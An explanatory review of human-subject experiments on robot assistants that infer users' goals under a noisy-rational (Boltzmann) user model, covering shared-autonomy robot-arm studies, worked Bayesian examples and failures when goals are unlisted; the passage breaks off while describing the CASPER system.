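# Do Assistants That Assume Noisy-Rational Users Help Real People? The Evidence from Human-Subject Experiments

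## The noisy-rational user model and how it can be tested

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a human model is a machine's built-in assumption about how a person with a given goal will act. Assistive machines need one because people seldom state their goals. For example, when someone uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two cups, the arm's software has to infer from the joystick movements which cup the person wants. To do this, it needs a model of how people move the joystick when they want each cup. The most common model assumes that people act rationally apart from random error. Researchers call it the noisy-rational model, or the Boltzmann model, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form for the energies of gas molecules.

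Real people also make systematic errors, such as misunderstanding the controls or avoiding a gamble that would pay off on average. Experiments can test whether an assistant that ignores these errors still helps people, and most of the evidence comes from shared autonomy and collaborative games.

In shared autonomy, the person's input and the machine's own action together control a device. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, give the example of a user with a motor impairment reaching for either a large water glass or a small pill bottle. The robot can leave most of the reach to the user, but lining up the gripper with a small bottle takes more help, so how much the robot should help depends on the target.

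Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formally defined the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward function. The function depends on a hidden parameter that only the human knows at the start, so the robot benefits from learning it. The joystick case is a small assistance game in which the cup is the hidden parameter. Solving an assistance game requires a model of the human, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero*. Their own game, set in Minecraft, has more than 10^400 possible goals.

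An assistant usually needs a human model both to predict what a person with a known goal will do next and to infer a person's goal from what they did. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call these forward and inverse uses.

### The formula

Suppose a person with goal g has several actions to choose from. Write Q_g(a) for the value of action a to someone with that goal, meaning how well things should go from here on if the person takes it. The noisy-rational model gives each action the probability

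P(a | g) = exp(β Q_g(a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(a′))

The numerator is a positive weight that rises exponentially with the action's value. The denominator sums these weights over every available action a′, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient is β. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best one (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*). With two actions worth 1 and 0, the better one has a probability of 0.55 at β = 0.2, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5.

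β has no meaning apart from the scale of the values. Doubling every Q has exactly the same effect as doubling β, so a β of 5 in one system and 1 in another does not tell us whose designers had more trust in their users.

The designer chooses the values, and they can be simple. Farhadi and colleagues give each joystick input a penalty instead of a value. The angle between the push and the straight line to the target has a weight of 0.7, and the difference between the push's strength and the ideal strength has a weight of 0.3. A "rational" user of that system pushes straight toward the target with the ideal force.

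*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) keeps the same formula but interprets β as the robot's confidence in its human model, since a low β may reflect a poor model rather than a person whose choices are noisy.

### From actions to goals

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, runs the formula backwards. The assistant starts with a probability for each goal. After each action it multiplies every goal's probability by P(a | g), the chance that a person with that goal would have done this, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

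P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

A minimal example shows what can go wrong. There are two goals, A and B, and two moves, each worth 1 to a person with the matching goal and 0 to a person with the other. A user wants A, but the controls confuse her, and she keeps making the move that fits B.

The formula gives her move a probability of e^β / (e^β + 1) under goal B and 1 / (e^β + 1) under goal A. Each such move therefore multiplies the odds for B by the ratio of the two, e^β. If the odds start even, three moves at β = 1 raise them to e^3, or about 20 to 1, which gives B, the wrong goal, a probability of about 0.95.

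Assuming more user error, by lowering β, delays the wrong conclusion but does not prevent it. At β = 0.2, the probability of B is only about 0.65 after three moves. But the user is still confused, and after fifteen moves the odds are again e^3 and the probability is about 0.95.

Working systems use the same arithmetic. In *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study a robot that picks objects off a table. If two objects start out equally likely to be the goal, the log odds between them equal β times the difference in path cost. The robot commits to an object once the probability that it is the goal reaches 0.9. With that threshold, the assistant in the example would commit to the wrong goal on the third move at β = 1 and on the eleventh at β = 0.2.

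By contrast, a user who understands the controls might accidentally slip on four moves out of fifteen, roughly the rate that the formula predicts at β = 1. The four slips multiply the odds for B by e^4 and the eleven good moves divide them by e^11, which leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of A. Even at β = 0.2, the same fifteen moves give A a probability of 0.80, and more moves would push it higher because random slips tend to cancel out.

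The assistant could not detect the problem here by estimating β from the user's behaviour, because a confused user who wants A looks just like a very competent user who wants B. If the assistant starts out undecided between β = 0.2 and β = 1, and between goals A and B, three wrong moves raise the probability of β = 1 from 0.5 to about 0.61 and the probability of B to 0.83.

### Errors that repeat

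A systematic error is a mistake that a person repeats in the same direction, so it does not average out over time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who treats departures from rationality as noise will conclude that this person likes smoking. The observer may correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow but is wrong about what the person values, so an assistant that acted on this conclusion would help the person smoke.

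Chan and colleagues list many candidates for such errors, including overrating one's control over chance events, optimism, pessimism, weighing losses more heavily than gains, and looking only a few steps ahead. Each shifts choices in a particular direction.

The noisy-rational model has a different problem when the goal is already known. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. The model still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, because once the goal is fixed, the probability of an action depends only on the present situation, not on past actions. An assistant that knows the goal therefore learns nothing from a repeated error, while one that doesn't know the goal infers the wrong one.

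Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in inferring what a person values. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred values grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. The theory doesn't settle which case applies to real users. Tung and colleagues guarantee that the robot will identify the right object with at least a chosen probability, but they assume a user who aims straight at the object and whose joystick noise averages to zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover a user who always pulls to the left.

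One fix keeps the formula but lets β vary from choice to choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for the ratings people give to help train language models, using another language model to estimate how likely each rating is to be biased. Unlike lowering β for every choice, this can discount the suspect choices and leave the sound ones at full weight, but it depends on identifying which choices are suspect.

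Noisy-rational inference can also fail when the user makes no error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape out of blocks. For the shape the person wants, the next block must go at the side. For the other candidate shape, side and top are equally good. The person correctly puts the block at the side. As β grows without limit, the model's probability for that move approaches 1 under the true goal and ½ under the other, so the odds for the true goal at most double. If the robot started with a probability of one quarter for the true goal, that probability rises only to 0.4 in the limit. No value of β raises it above one half, so the robot finishes the wrong shape.

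### The rivals

One way to avoid this problem is to learn behaviour from recordings instead of deriving it from goals. A learned human model is trained on records of what people did to predict their next action. The simplest training method is behaviour cloning, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, describe as ordinary supervised learning. The program takes in the situation and outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts it until the probabilities match what people did. If the recordings include many users who wanted A and got the controls wrong in the same way, the cloned model will give the "wrong" move a high probability under goal A. This removes the false inference in the example without anyone needing to know why the users made the mistake.

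A learned model requires recordings of people doing the same task with the same controls, and knowledge of what each of them wanted. Ho and Griffiths describe a trade-off between accuracy and generality. A learned model can be more accurate where data are plentiful but may not transfer even to a related task, whereas a rational model needs only the values of the outcomes to make predictions in a new setting. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction between treating the human as a black box and building in a "theory of mind", an assumption that the person is an agent pursuing a goal.

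Belief-aware models keep that assumption, but they also represent what the person believes about the physics or the assistant, and they allow those beliefs to be wrong or to change. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models users who act sensibly given a mistaken idea of how the controls move the machine. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people whose memory has faded, such as someone who searches for a phone in one unlikely place after another. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) models what people think the AI's goal is.

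Some of these models, including those of Reddy and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, keep the Boltzmann formula but redefine Q as the value the person *believes* the action to have. In the example, if the user thinks the two controls are swapped, then when she wants A, she believes the move that fits B is worth 1, and the formula predicts that move correctly.

This creates an ambiguity, because the model predicts the same moves from a user who wants A but has the controls backwards as from one who wants B and understands them. Suppose the assistant starts with an 80 per cent probability that the user understands the controls. If she actually wants A and has them backwards, her wrong moves raise the assistant's probability for B towards 80 per cent but never past it, because the odds between the two explanations never exceed 4 to 1. This is much better than approaching certainty, but the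 assistant still favours the wrong goal. Reddy and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by first watching users on tasks where the goal is known, which separates the user's belief about the controls from her goal.

Despite this, the plain noisy-rational model is still used. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) call it "widely used in shared autonomy" and use it for their own robot arm. The 2026 systems of Farhadi and colleagues and of Tung and colleagues are also built around it. The model needs no recordings of users and has one number to set.

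### What a test can compare

The most direct test of a human model gives people two assistants that differ only in that model. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compares a robot that treats its partner as noisy-rational with one that allows for people's attitudes to risk. If people do better with one robot, the human model is the likely reason. But they may do better still with no assistant at all.

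Experimenters test whether assistance is useful by comparing it with no assistance. Reddy and colleagues, for instance, had people play a computer game with and without their assistant. A gain shows that the system as a whole is useful, but it is little evidence about the human model on its own, because a motor may simply be steadier than a beginner's hand, regardless of how the software models people.

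The easiest tests to run involve no live assistance. Researchers can check how well each human model predicts the next action in recordings of people. They can also build a human proxy, a program trained on human data that stands in for a person, and have the assistant work with that. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two, training assistants with a model cloned from one part and testing them with a proxy cloned from the other. Such tests are easy to repeat, and they let researchers try many assistants that they would not want to test on volunteers.

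Recordings of people working alone cannot show how people adjust to an assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items of office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that starts with no information about her tastes and assumes she acts as if alone would interpret the two paperclips as a sign of a marked preference and make 90 more. Those would be worth 46.8 to her, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. Once she understands how the robot reacts, she does better to make one of each. A proxy cloned from recordings of people working alone would not make that adjustment, so only a live study, in which real people use the assistant while it acts, can detect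 it.

In all three designs, experimenters cannot directly observe what a real person wants. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason for using simulated people. Experimenters with live participants usually avoid the problem by assigning the goal, which makes errors easy to count but means that participants pursue a goal that is not their own.

The labels on experimental conditions also need careful reading, especially in studies of games. Many of these studies compare a learned human model with self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself and so comes to expect a partner who acts as it does. Yu and colleagues describe this as equivalent to assuming that the human is optimal. Carroll and colleagues say "optimal or similar to them", which is slightly broader, because agents trained together can also settle on private conventions. They report that in the card game Hanabi, such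 agents came to use a hint about the colour red or yellow to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

Neither description fits the noisy-rational model. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) points out that under this model even a poor choice has some probability, which rises as β falls. An agent that plans with the formula will therefore hedge when β is low. Suppose it can take a risky path, on which the pair earns 8 if the person makes the right move and 1 if not, or a safe path that earns 6 either way. An agent that assumes an optimal partner takes the risky path. An agent that assumes a noisy-rational partner with β = 0.1 gives the right move a probability of 0.67, expects about 5.7 from the risky path and takes the safe one. At β = 1 it would take the risky path too, so the two assumptions lead to the same choice when β is high enough. An experiment in which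 a learned model beats self-play has tested the assumption of a perfect or like-minded partner, and a noisy-rational assistant might have done better or worse than either agent.

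## Robot-arm control that infers the user's goal from joystick input

A robot hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, which is more than most people can steer at once with a joystick. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) built an assistant to help with the steering and ran an early live test of the noisy-rational user model. Users picked up a canteen, a block or a cup. They moved the hand horizontally with one joystick and vertically with another, while the software inferred which object they wanted and helped the hand reach and grasp it.

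### From a push on the joystick to a belief

The software keeps a probability for each object. Together these probabilities form its belief, which it updates whenever the user pushes a joystick.

The software first finds the way of reaching each object from the hand's present position that adds up to the smallest penalty. The penalty mostly reflects time, since each moment away from the object adds a fixed amount, which shrinks to zero over the last stretch. For each object, the software then calculates how much more penalty the user's push would add than the best possible push. The probability of the push falls exponentially with this extra penalty, as in the Boltzmann formula, and the software uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each object is the goal.

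Suppose each of the three objects starts with a one-third probability of being the user's goal. The user pushes left, which has no extra cost for someone who wants the canteen, an extra cost of 1 for someone who wants the block, and 2 for someone who wants the cup. The push is then e times less likely if the user wants the block than if they want the canteen, and e² times less likely if they want the cup. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the canteen has a probability of 0.67, the block 0.24 and the cup 0.09. A second push with the same extra costs raises the canteen's probability to 0.87.

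The software uses only the user's joystick input as evidence of the goal. The arm's motion partly reflects what the software has already inferred, so counting it too would make the software more confident in whatever goal it guessed first.

### Averaging over goals, or waiting for one

To choose a movement, the software estimates the penalty the arm would still accumulate on the way to each goal, weights each estimate by that goal's probability and adds up the results. It adds a further penalty for departing from the joystick command. The arm moves in the direction that lowers the total.

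An exact solution would have to plan for every input the user might later give, which takes too much computation. Hindsight optimisation avoids this by calculating costs as if the software were about to learn the true goal, so the arm never moves just to find out what the user wants. The version in the study also assumes that the robot will finish the task alone, so a mistaken model of the user can distort the software's belief about the goal but not its cost estimate for each goal.

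The conventional alternative is for the software to predict the user's most likely goal and then blend two commands, (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's command, P is the robot's own command for that goal, and α rises from 0 to 1 with the software's confidence. Javdani and colleagues took their version from *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013).

The methods differ most when several objects lie in roughly the same direction. For example, two cups might be 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 5 cm to the left of centre and the other 5 cm to the right, each with a 0.5 probability of being the goal. If confidence is the gap between the two probabilities, it is zero, and blending gives no help. Averaging over the two goals moves the arm forward, because moving 10 cm straight ahead brings the hand 9.9 cm closer to both cups. Moving 10 cm directly towards the left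 cup would bring the hand 10 cm closer to that cup and 9.6 cm closer to the other, an average of 9.8 cm.

If the hand is midway between two equally likely cups, every centimetre it moves towards one takes it a centimetre further from the other, so averaging gives no help either. Once one cup reaches a probability of 0.8, a 10 cm move towards it brings the hand 6 cm closer to the user's goal on average. The probabilities then differ by 0.6, so blending would also help, at 60 per cent strength.

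In the first layout, a bad model of the user also does little harm at first. Even if the software gave the wrong cup a probability of 100%, its first 10 cm of movement would bring the hand 9.6 cm closer to the right one. The error does serious harm only when the hand is near enough to the cups for the paths to separate.

### What ten users did

Javdani and colleagues recruited nine men and one woman, all with experience in robotics but none with this system. Each participant picked up each object once with each of the two methods, labelled "method1" and "method2". Half used blending first. Before the recorded trials, participants practised steering the arm without help and then grasping each object with both methods. The experimenters measured the time to each grasp and the total joystick input, and afterwards asked for ratings from 1 to 7.

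Averaging was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less input (p = 0.021). Users noticed the gain in speed but still leaned towards blending. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending a mean rating of 4.9 and averaging 4.1. On a direct preference scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (averaging), with 4 as neutral, the mean was 2.9. Neither difference was statistically significant with only ten users.

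Users felt more in control with blending. One said that averaging had become a little faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own. Another disliked averaging at first but came to prefer it slightly.

In the recordings, one user who preferred averaging let the robot do most of the work and corrected it only when necessary. Along one of the three axes, this person gave no input in any of the three trials, because the assistance was already moving towards all the objects. Users who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance. In one such trial, the user's inputs opposed even the movement that the robot would have made if it had known the true goal. The problem was the robot's route, because the cost function rewarded only getting closer to the object and didn't account for other factors, such as possible collisions. This user was still faster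 with averaging.

Both methods inferred the goal with the same noisy-rational model, so the study compares two ways of acting on an inference and does not test whether this model of the user is better or worse than another. It also cannot show how much either method helped compared with no assistance, because users steered unassisted only during practice.

The blending software's measure of confidence also complicates the comparison of methods. In the experiment, the software used the distance to the nearest target rather than the gap between probabilities, and confidence stayed at zero until the hand came within a set range. Blending therefore gave no help before then, even if the user's first pushes had already made the goal clear, whereas averaging helped from the starting position. Some of the time averaging saved may have come from helping earlier, which blending could also do with a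 different measure of confidence.

### Users who respond to the assistance

Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes users ignore the assistance when they choose their inputs. The user who let the arm do most of the work was plainly taking the assistance into account. When someone releases the joystick, the model doesn't change the probability it assigns to each goal, although the person may have let go because the arm was heading for the right object.

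People may even change their goal to match the robot's. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) asked participants which of two bottles they wanted a robot arm to clear first, then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice. One version of the robot estimated how willing each person was to switch and, if they seemed willing, kept moving towards its own choice. By the third and last trial, 9 of the 16 people who used it were guiding the arm to the robot's bottle. When the robot instead helped with whichever goal it inferred, as Javdani and colleagues' does, only 2 of 17 people switched in any trial.

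An assistant that assumes a fixed goal would wrongly infer from such a switch that the person had wanted the second bottle all along. The experiment is weaker evidence that the switch benefited anyone, because the second bottle was better only in the robot's scoring, where it was worth 11 points and the first was worth 10. The difference in points stood in for practical reasons to prefer one bottle, such as weight.

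*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) studied how users behave when they can see the robot's belief about their goal. In an online study with 25 people and another with 10 people and a real arm, participants gave less input when a display showed the probability of each goal. The researchers then changed the noisy-rational model so that it weights the effort of pushing the joystick by the displayed probability of the user's true goal. Pushing is therefore worth the effort when the robot is wrong about the goal but not when it is already right.

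With this change, letting go of the joystick is evidence about the user's goal. Suppose the display shows a probability of 0.9 for a fork and 0.1 for a spoon, and the user can either let go or push one unit straight towards the object they want. At β = 5, the revised model gives letting go a probability of 0.38 if the user wants the fork and 0.01 if the user wants the spoon. Letting go therefore multiplies the odds that the user wants the fork by about 34. With the original cost of effort, both probabilities would be 0.5, so letting go would not change the odds.

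Hoegerman and colleagues tested the revised human model in a second study with a real arm. Two of the three conditions displayed the robot's belief and differed only in the human model, so the study allowed a direct comparison that the 2015 experiment did not. The revised model did better on both performance and ratings. It is still a noisy-rational model, with one false assumption about the user removed.

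### Motion that shows the inferred goal

Liu and colleagues use the arm's motion, instead of a display, to show the user which goal the robot has inferred. When two objects lie close together, the shortest paths to them look much alike. Users then cannot tell whether the robot has inferred the right goal, so they keep steering even when they could let go of the joystick.

For each candidate movement, the software calculates how likely a noisy-rational person would be to make it if they were heading for the inferred object, and how likely if they were heading for the most likely alternative. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities measures how legible the movement is. The software multiplies this by a weight, adds a score for closeness to the goal and picks the movement with the highest total. The arm takes the shortest path if the weight is zero, and swings out a little towards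 the side that distinguishes the inferred object if the weight is positive. Here the Boltzmann formula also models how a person watching the arm will interpret its movements.

The researchers first had 20 people steer an on-screen dot towards one of two goals about 36 pixels apart. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred. With shortest-path assistance, participants felt understood in 38 per cent of trials and named the inferred goal correctly in 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. Both figures were 96 per cent with a moderate weight on legibility, and doubling that weight raised them to 99 per cent. But the higher weight did not improve ratings of collaboration, and some participants found the assistance too assertive.

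Next, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, five times with each kind of motion. They did not know which kind they were using. Every difference in the table was statistically significant.

| Mean result | Shortest path | Legible motion |
|---|---|---|
| How intuitive the robot was (1–10) | 5.08 | 8.25 |
| How well they collaborated (1–10) | 5.28 | 8.17 |
| Joystick effort | 19.96 | 14.50 |
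| Time per trial | 9.91 s | 11.13 s |

Legible motion took 12 per cent longer but required 27 per cent less effort from users. In 2015, users had tended to prefer the slower system because it left them in control. In this study, users rated legible motion, the slower system, much higher even though they steered less.

Again, both conditions used the same human model to infer goals, so the experiment tests a way of moving the arm. The method works because people watch the arm and let go once they see that it has inferred their goal. This undermines the model's assumption that people ignore what the arm is doing. Unlike Hoegerman and colleagues' revised model, this one infers almost nothing about the goal when a user lets go.

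Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and they warn that legible motion could make such an error harder for the user to ignore. In an earlier experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, reported in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, eight students used body movements to steer a robot that was designed to head for the wrong object in some tasks. Those tasks took 30 seconds longer on average, and the delay was worse when the robot took over early than when it always left the user some control. Users said they distrusted the version that took over and could not tell from its motion whether it was right. Legible motion would let them see the mistake sooner, but they would still have to overcome an arm whose share of control increases with its confidence.

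### Speed or felt control

Speed is easy to measure, and people often prefer faster help. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, time and preference were correlated (r = 0.66), but the difference in time didn't fully explain some preferences. On hard tasks where the robot guessed the goal correctly, some users strongly preferred the version that took over early, even though it saved little time, because they appreciated its precision. On easy tasks where it also guessed correctly, some preferred the version that never took over, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

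One explanation is that users may want to keep control because they can't see what goal the robot has inferred. If so, showing them the inferred goal should make assistance more welcome. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, found some support for this with 25 people who used the same assistance with and without messages about the inferred goal. With the messages, the robot's inference matched the user's goal more of the time. Since the inference software was identical, the improvement must have come from people changing their inputs. When participants chose a favourite from six ways of controlling the arm, only two people in one task and one in the other picked assistance without messages, about as many as picked no assistance. However, only one of the four message designs reliably raised trust, and only in the more cluttered task.

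Insurance against the robot's mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because people also feel a loss of control when the robot is right. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave 24 people a robot arm that already had the correct target, so it had nothing to infer. As the robot's share of the control rose, its hand took a shorter path, but participants had a weaker sense that they were moving it. A perfect model of the user would not have prevented this, because there was no error to correct.

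Time alone is too narrow a measure of whether assistance helps. Speed matters a great deal to someone who has to lift every meal with a robot arm, but participants in these experiments had no use for the canteen or the box, so the seconds saved are a poor guide to what the help was worth to them. Ratings of control are also limited, because people give them after a few minutes with an unfamiliar machine. Researchers still tend to put speed first. For instance, the hypotheses of *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) concern retrieval time, control input and the robot's path, while participants' sense of control appears in a questionnaire.

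Letting people set the level of help themselves would be more informative. Collier and colleagues tried this with a dial that ran from no assistance to full autonomy, and told participants that time did not matter. The average setting was near full autonomy in 20 per cent of trials and at zero in 5 per cent. It was at or near the midpoint in just over half, but the dial started there, and in two thirds of trials participants did not touch it once the task was under way.

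Longer use would also help. Collier and colleagues describe an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm under either manual or fully autonomous control. Autonomous control took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Javdani and colleagues point out that completion times were indistinguishable, so the study cannot show how much speed these users would have given up to keep control.

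## Teleoperation when the robot's list of goals is wrong or incomplete

In the experiments described so far, the robot's list of possible goals included the one the user wanted. In daily life, people will eventually reach for something that isn't on the list. An assistant that infers goals with Bayes' rule then can't represent what the user wants, and its help can leave the user worse off than no help.

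### Why an unlisted goal looks like a listed one

Bayes' rule compares the goals on the list only with each other. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so one goal can look almost certain even when none of them explains the user's behaviour well.

Suppose a robot's list of goals contains only a notepad and a tape measure, and the user wants to open a drawer next to the notepad. The user's path so far is 2 units worse than the best path to the notepad and 5 units worse than the best path to the tape measure. At β = 1, the noisy-rational model gives this path a weight of e^−2, or 0.14, for the notepad and e^−5, or 0.007, for the tape measure. Both goals fit badly, since a perfect path would have a weight of 1. But the notepad's weight is 20 times the tape measure's, so if the two goals started out equally likely, the notepad now has a probability of 0.95.

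*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) shows this failure on a real robot arm. The robot's list of goals contained only a notepad and a tape measure, but the user wanted a drawer. The drawer and the notepad were both in front of the robot, so its help at first moved the arm the right way. When the user turned towards the drawer, the robot kept pulling towards the notepad and the arm got stuck.

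The arm got stuck because the robot blended its own command with the user's. Once the hand is between the notepad and the drawer, the two commands point in opposite directions. If they are equally strong and the robot has half the control, they cancel out. If the robot has 70 per cent of the control, the hand moves back towards the notepad at 40 per cent of full speed, however hard the user pushes. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) describes a similar "conflict for control" in steering mobile robots, in which the operator and the robot keep overriding each other because the operator cannot tell the robot what they intend.

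Jonnavittula and Losey present the drawer case as a representative example but don't report how often it happens or how much time users lose to it. Their live study, with ten people, included Bayesian assistance only for goals on the robot's list, where it required about as much effort from users as the researchers' own method.

Their method replaces the list of goals with a human model learned from recordings of the user's earlier behaviour. One neural network estimates the task from what the user has done so far. A second predicts the movement the user made at this point in similar recordings, and the robot uses that prediction as its own command. A third checks whether the current behaviour resembles anything in the recordings, and the robot's share of control falls if it doesn't. Participants did two tasks that were new to the robot, reaching for a cup and opening a drawer, nine times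 each, and the researchers retrained the networks after every three trials. After six recorded repetitions, people spent less time steering than they did with no assistance. The robot still gives no help on the first few attempts at a new task, but nothing should make it pull the arm elsewhere either.

### Withdrawing help when no goal fits

Bayes' rule keeps the ratio between the two weights in the example and discards the fact that both are small. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, use the discarded information. Their robot estimates a separate β for each listed goal and treats it as a measure of how well that goal explains what the user has done:

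β = tk / (2(λ + C))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in each command, and C is the extra cost of the user's path compared with the best path to that goal. The constant λ keeps the estimate finite when the path is perfect. Dividing the extra cost by time matters because even a good user makes more small errors on a longer path.

The robot picks the most likely goal. If the β for that goal is 1 or less, the user keeps full control. If it is above 1, the robot's share of control is 1 − 1/β. With ten time steps and four dimensions, and with λ ignored, an extra cost of 4 gives a β of 5 and the robot a share of 0.8. If the extra cost is 25 for the notepad and 40 for the tape measure, the β estimates are 0.8 and 0.5, so the robot gives no help. With β fixed at 1, Bayes' rule would still make the notepad virtually certain.

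Zurek and colleagues checked this by moving a simulated arm along the best path to a goal that wasn't on the robot's list. The probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, so a robot that relied on probability would have taken full control. The estimated β stayed low enough that the user kept full control.

Designers have to calibrate the method because β depends on the scale of the costs. If they scale the costs up, a robot that used to help may stop helping. A low β may mean that the user is doing something new or, as Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, that the user has a listed goal but is very clumsy. The method also doesn't protect against a systematic error that leads the user straight to another listed object, because a confused user then looks like a competent one with a different goal.

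Eleven people tested the method from home, using a keyboard to steer a simulated arm, because the pandemic ruled out work with a real one. Each used three conditions: no assistance, conventional blending, and the new method. The blending software raised the robot's share of control as the robot's hand approached the likeliest goal. Zurek and colleagues chose this rule because it is less prone to error than one based on probability, so they did not test the new method against the weakest form of blending. Participants moved the arm to a goal on the robot's list, moved it to one not on the list, and poured from a cup, a task that was also not on the list. The researchers counted key presses and measured how far each path strayed from a reference path shown to participants beforehand.

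When the goal was on the robot's list, the new method reduced effort and error compared with no assistance, and did about as well as blending. On the two unlisted tasks, it required significantly fewer key presses than blending (p = 0.0005) and led to less error (p = 0.005). Zurek and colleagues don't report a direct test of blending against no assistance. But the new method, which withdrew its help on these tasks, performed almost the same as no assistance, so blending probably left these users worse off than steering alone.

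Blending did, however, score best on one measure, the smoothness of movement in the pouring task, apparently because it forced the arm to the wrong place and stopped people from pouring. A study that measured only smoothness would have counted this as successful assistance.

Participants then gave five demonstrations of each unlisted task, from which the robot learned a new goal to add to its list. After that, its help reduced effort in both tasks and made pouring smoother, but it did not make the simple reach more accurate. Users' ratings also rose only after the robot had learned the new tasks. Before that, they were low even when it withdrew its help. The questions were about whether the robot had understood the user and whether its assistance was useful, so a robot that correctly did nothing could hardly score well.

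### What RBII assumes about the user

The largest measured loss from goal inference comes from a 2025 study that used recursive Bayesian intent inference (RBII). *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) describes two versions of RBII, which make different assumptions about the user.

RBII-1 weights each goal only by its distance from the gripper, using exp(−κd), where d is the distance and κ is a constant. This resembles the Boltzmann formula, but it scores the gripper's position instead of the user's choice of action. Someone who pushes hard away from a nearby cup still adds to the evidence for that cup while the gripper is closer to it than to any other goal.

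RBII-2 adds a noisy-rational model of the joystick input. For each goal, the software compares the direction of the user's push with the direction in which the robot itself would move. The model treats a push as less likely the larger the angle between the two. Jain and Argall fitted β to data from a pilot experiment and got 0.045, but the paper gives no unit for the angle, so it is unclear how noisy the modeled user is. If the angle is in radians, a push 90 degrees off course is only 1.07 times less likely than a perfect one, which would make the user nearly random. If it is in degrees, the same push is 57 times less likely.

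At each step, both versions of the software assume a 10 per cent chance that the user has switched goals. With two goals on the list, each therefore starts the next step with a probability of at least 0.1, so the robot can recover quickly. This doesn't help when the user's goal is unlisted, because the robot can only shift its belief to another listed goal.

The robot's share of control depends on the gap between the two highest probabilities. It is zero up to a gap of 0.3 and reaches its maximum of 0.7 above a gap of 0.9. In the drawer example, the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would be just enough for the maximum. A robot with that share can overpower the user.

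Jain and Argall asked 12 novices to do four tasks with a real robot arm, and the robot's list included every goal. Participants were faster with both versions of the assistance, RBII-1 and RBII-2, than when steering unassisted (p < 0.001), and faster with RBII-2 than with RBII-1 (p < 0.05). This is evidence that adding a noisy-rational model of joystick input to a distance rule helps. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values, because participants did every task first unaided, then with RBII-1 and then with RBII-2, so practice may explain part of both gains.

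Jain and Argall warn that help towards the wrong goal is usually worse than no help. Their experiment gave RBII little opportunity to help towards the wrong goal.

### CASPER against RBII and unaided steering

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested RBII in much more varied tasks. CASPER is the team's own assistant for a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes both images and text, to list plausible actions from the camera picture, such as putting a toy in a basket. It then makes several parallel requests for the model to pick an action from the list based on how the robot has been moving, and suggests an action only if enough of the answers agree. If the user accepts by pressing a key, the robot carries out the action by itself, using one of eight programmed skills.

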